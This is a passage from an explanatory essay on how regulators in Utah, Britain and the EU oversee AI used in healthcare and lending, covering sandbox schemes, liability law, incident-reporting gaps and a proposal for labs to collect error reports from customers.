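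The same contract bars Nolla from passing patients' data, or information derived from it, to third parties other than pharmacies, doctors who treat the patient, state auditors and technical suppliers that need the data to run the service. The exceptions don't include a lab that wants to improve its model. The privacy rule is reasonable, but if a system like Nolla's runs on a frontier model, the lab might learn of the system's mistakes mainly from public reports. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah publishes summaries of Doctronic's data, so a lab could at least read those.

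It is also unclear whether Utah had the authority to allow this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Patients in that pilot are therefore relying on the FDA's decision not to act, which it could reverse.

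### Britain's two schemes

British regulators offer advice and testing instead of exemptions from the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, started AI Live Testing in autumn 2025. Under the scheme, firms ready to use AI with real customers work with the regulator and Advai, a specialist testing company. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and its projects covered complaints, debt and help with spending and saving. The usual rules still apply, so a customer who gets bad advice has the same rights as anyone else.

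This arrangement lets a bank ask its regulator how to test a tool before anything goes wrong, which should make the bank less likely to hide problems. But the FCA planned to publish its evaluation only around the end of 2026, more than a year after testing began. Until then, a small lender outside the first group could learn what the big banks were trying, but not how often their tools failed. Utah, by contrast, published error figures after five months.

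The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a programme for AI medical devices called AI Airlock. The programme's pilot, which ended in 2025, included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and an Automedica product that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The published lessons were mostly about gathering evidence. They covered how to measure whether a language model invents things, explain a prediction to a clinician, and notice when a product gets worse after it goes on sale. A second round of seven products followed, including AI note-takers.

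The Airlock relied heavily on simulations and workshops, so it couldn't show whether patients did better. It may still be more useful to other developers than a single success rate, such as Doctronic's 91%, which applies only to Doctronic. For example, a firm building a note-taker can reuse a good test for invented sentences.

Neither country's schemes can cover more than a small part of what firms are trying. If a regulator admits ten firms every six months, it would need 50 years to admit 1,000. Most firms' experiments will happen under ordinary law.

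### Who answers for an error

In the United States, responsibility falls mainly on whoever is closest to the patient or borrower. A patient harmed by a wrong dose will usually sue the doctor and the hospital, and has to show that they were careless. Suing the software company is harder, partly because courts don't agree on whether software counts as a product. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the patient still has to prove the rest of the case.

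Federal banking regulators similarly told banks in 2023 guidance that hiring an outside supplier doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibility. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so a lender can't just say that the model's score was too low. Banks therefore have good reason to test a model before using it for loans, although they may know much less about the model than the lab does.

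Reporting duties have large gaps. An American hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a death. But Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the basis of the advice, and a general chatbot isn't usually a medical device. California requires frontier labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition covers events such as a catastrophe or an injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. An AI summary that leads a nurse to give one patient ten times the right dose would almost certainly not count.

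The European Union asks more of developers, but many of its requirements have not yet taken effect. Its AI Act treats AI for credit scoring, and for many medical devices, as high-risk. Firms that use such systems will have to monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for lending and August 2027 for medical devices, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Labs with the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, including deaths, to the EU's AI Office, but they can report only the incidents they are told about.

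The EU's new product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI tool won't have to prove that its maker was careless. A lab could also be liable if its model is a defective part of someone else's tool. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, which should help patients who don't know how the tool works. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a small business that fails because a bank's AI wrongly refused it a loan will have to rely on other laws.

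### Where relying on customers leaves a gap

The rules and incidents above imply roughly this division of work:

| | What they answer for | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The model, its safeguards and the most serious incidents | Misuse and patterns across many customers | What happened to the patient or borrower |
| Firm | The decision to use AI and its results | Outcomes in its own records | Whether other firms have the same problem |
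| Professional | Judgement in each case | A wrong answer about someone they know | Missing facts and errors across many cases |
| Regulator | Approval, inspection and penalties | What firms report or inspectors demand | Whatever nobody reports |

Oversight depends more on individual professionals than this suggests, because a firm will often meet its duties by requiring a doctor or loan officer to approve what the AI writes. The trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya gives reason not to rely on that approval. An expert panel found that clinical officers were wrong in most of their decisions about the AI's most urgent advice. When a hospital gives a doctor 60 AI-written notes to sign at the end of a shift, the main effect is to make the doctor responsible for any errors.

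Monitoring is weakest across firms that use the same model. Suppose a lab's update makes a model drop the word "not" from one clinic note in 20,000. If 300 hospitals each write 1,000 notes a week with it, the update will produce about 15 wrong notes a week, nearly all in different hospitals. A nurse who spots one will correct it and carry on working. Anyone who saw all 15 together would suspect the update, but in most cases no law requires the hospitals to report the errors to the lab.

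A lab could write that duty into its contracts. It could require customers in healthcare and finance to report serious errors within a few days, with names removed, and promise to warn other customers in return. Hospitals would worry that a patient's lawyer could use such a report against them. A lab can't guarantee that this won't happen, but Congress can, and a 2005 law already protects reports that American hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. Hospitals could report AI errors to these organisations, which could pass the patterns on to the labs.
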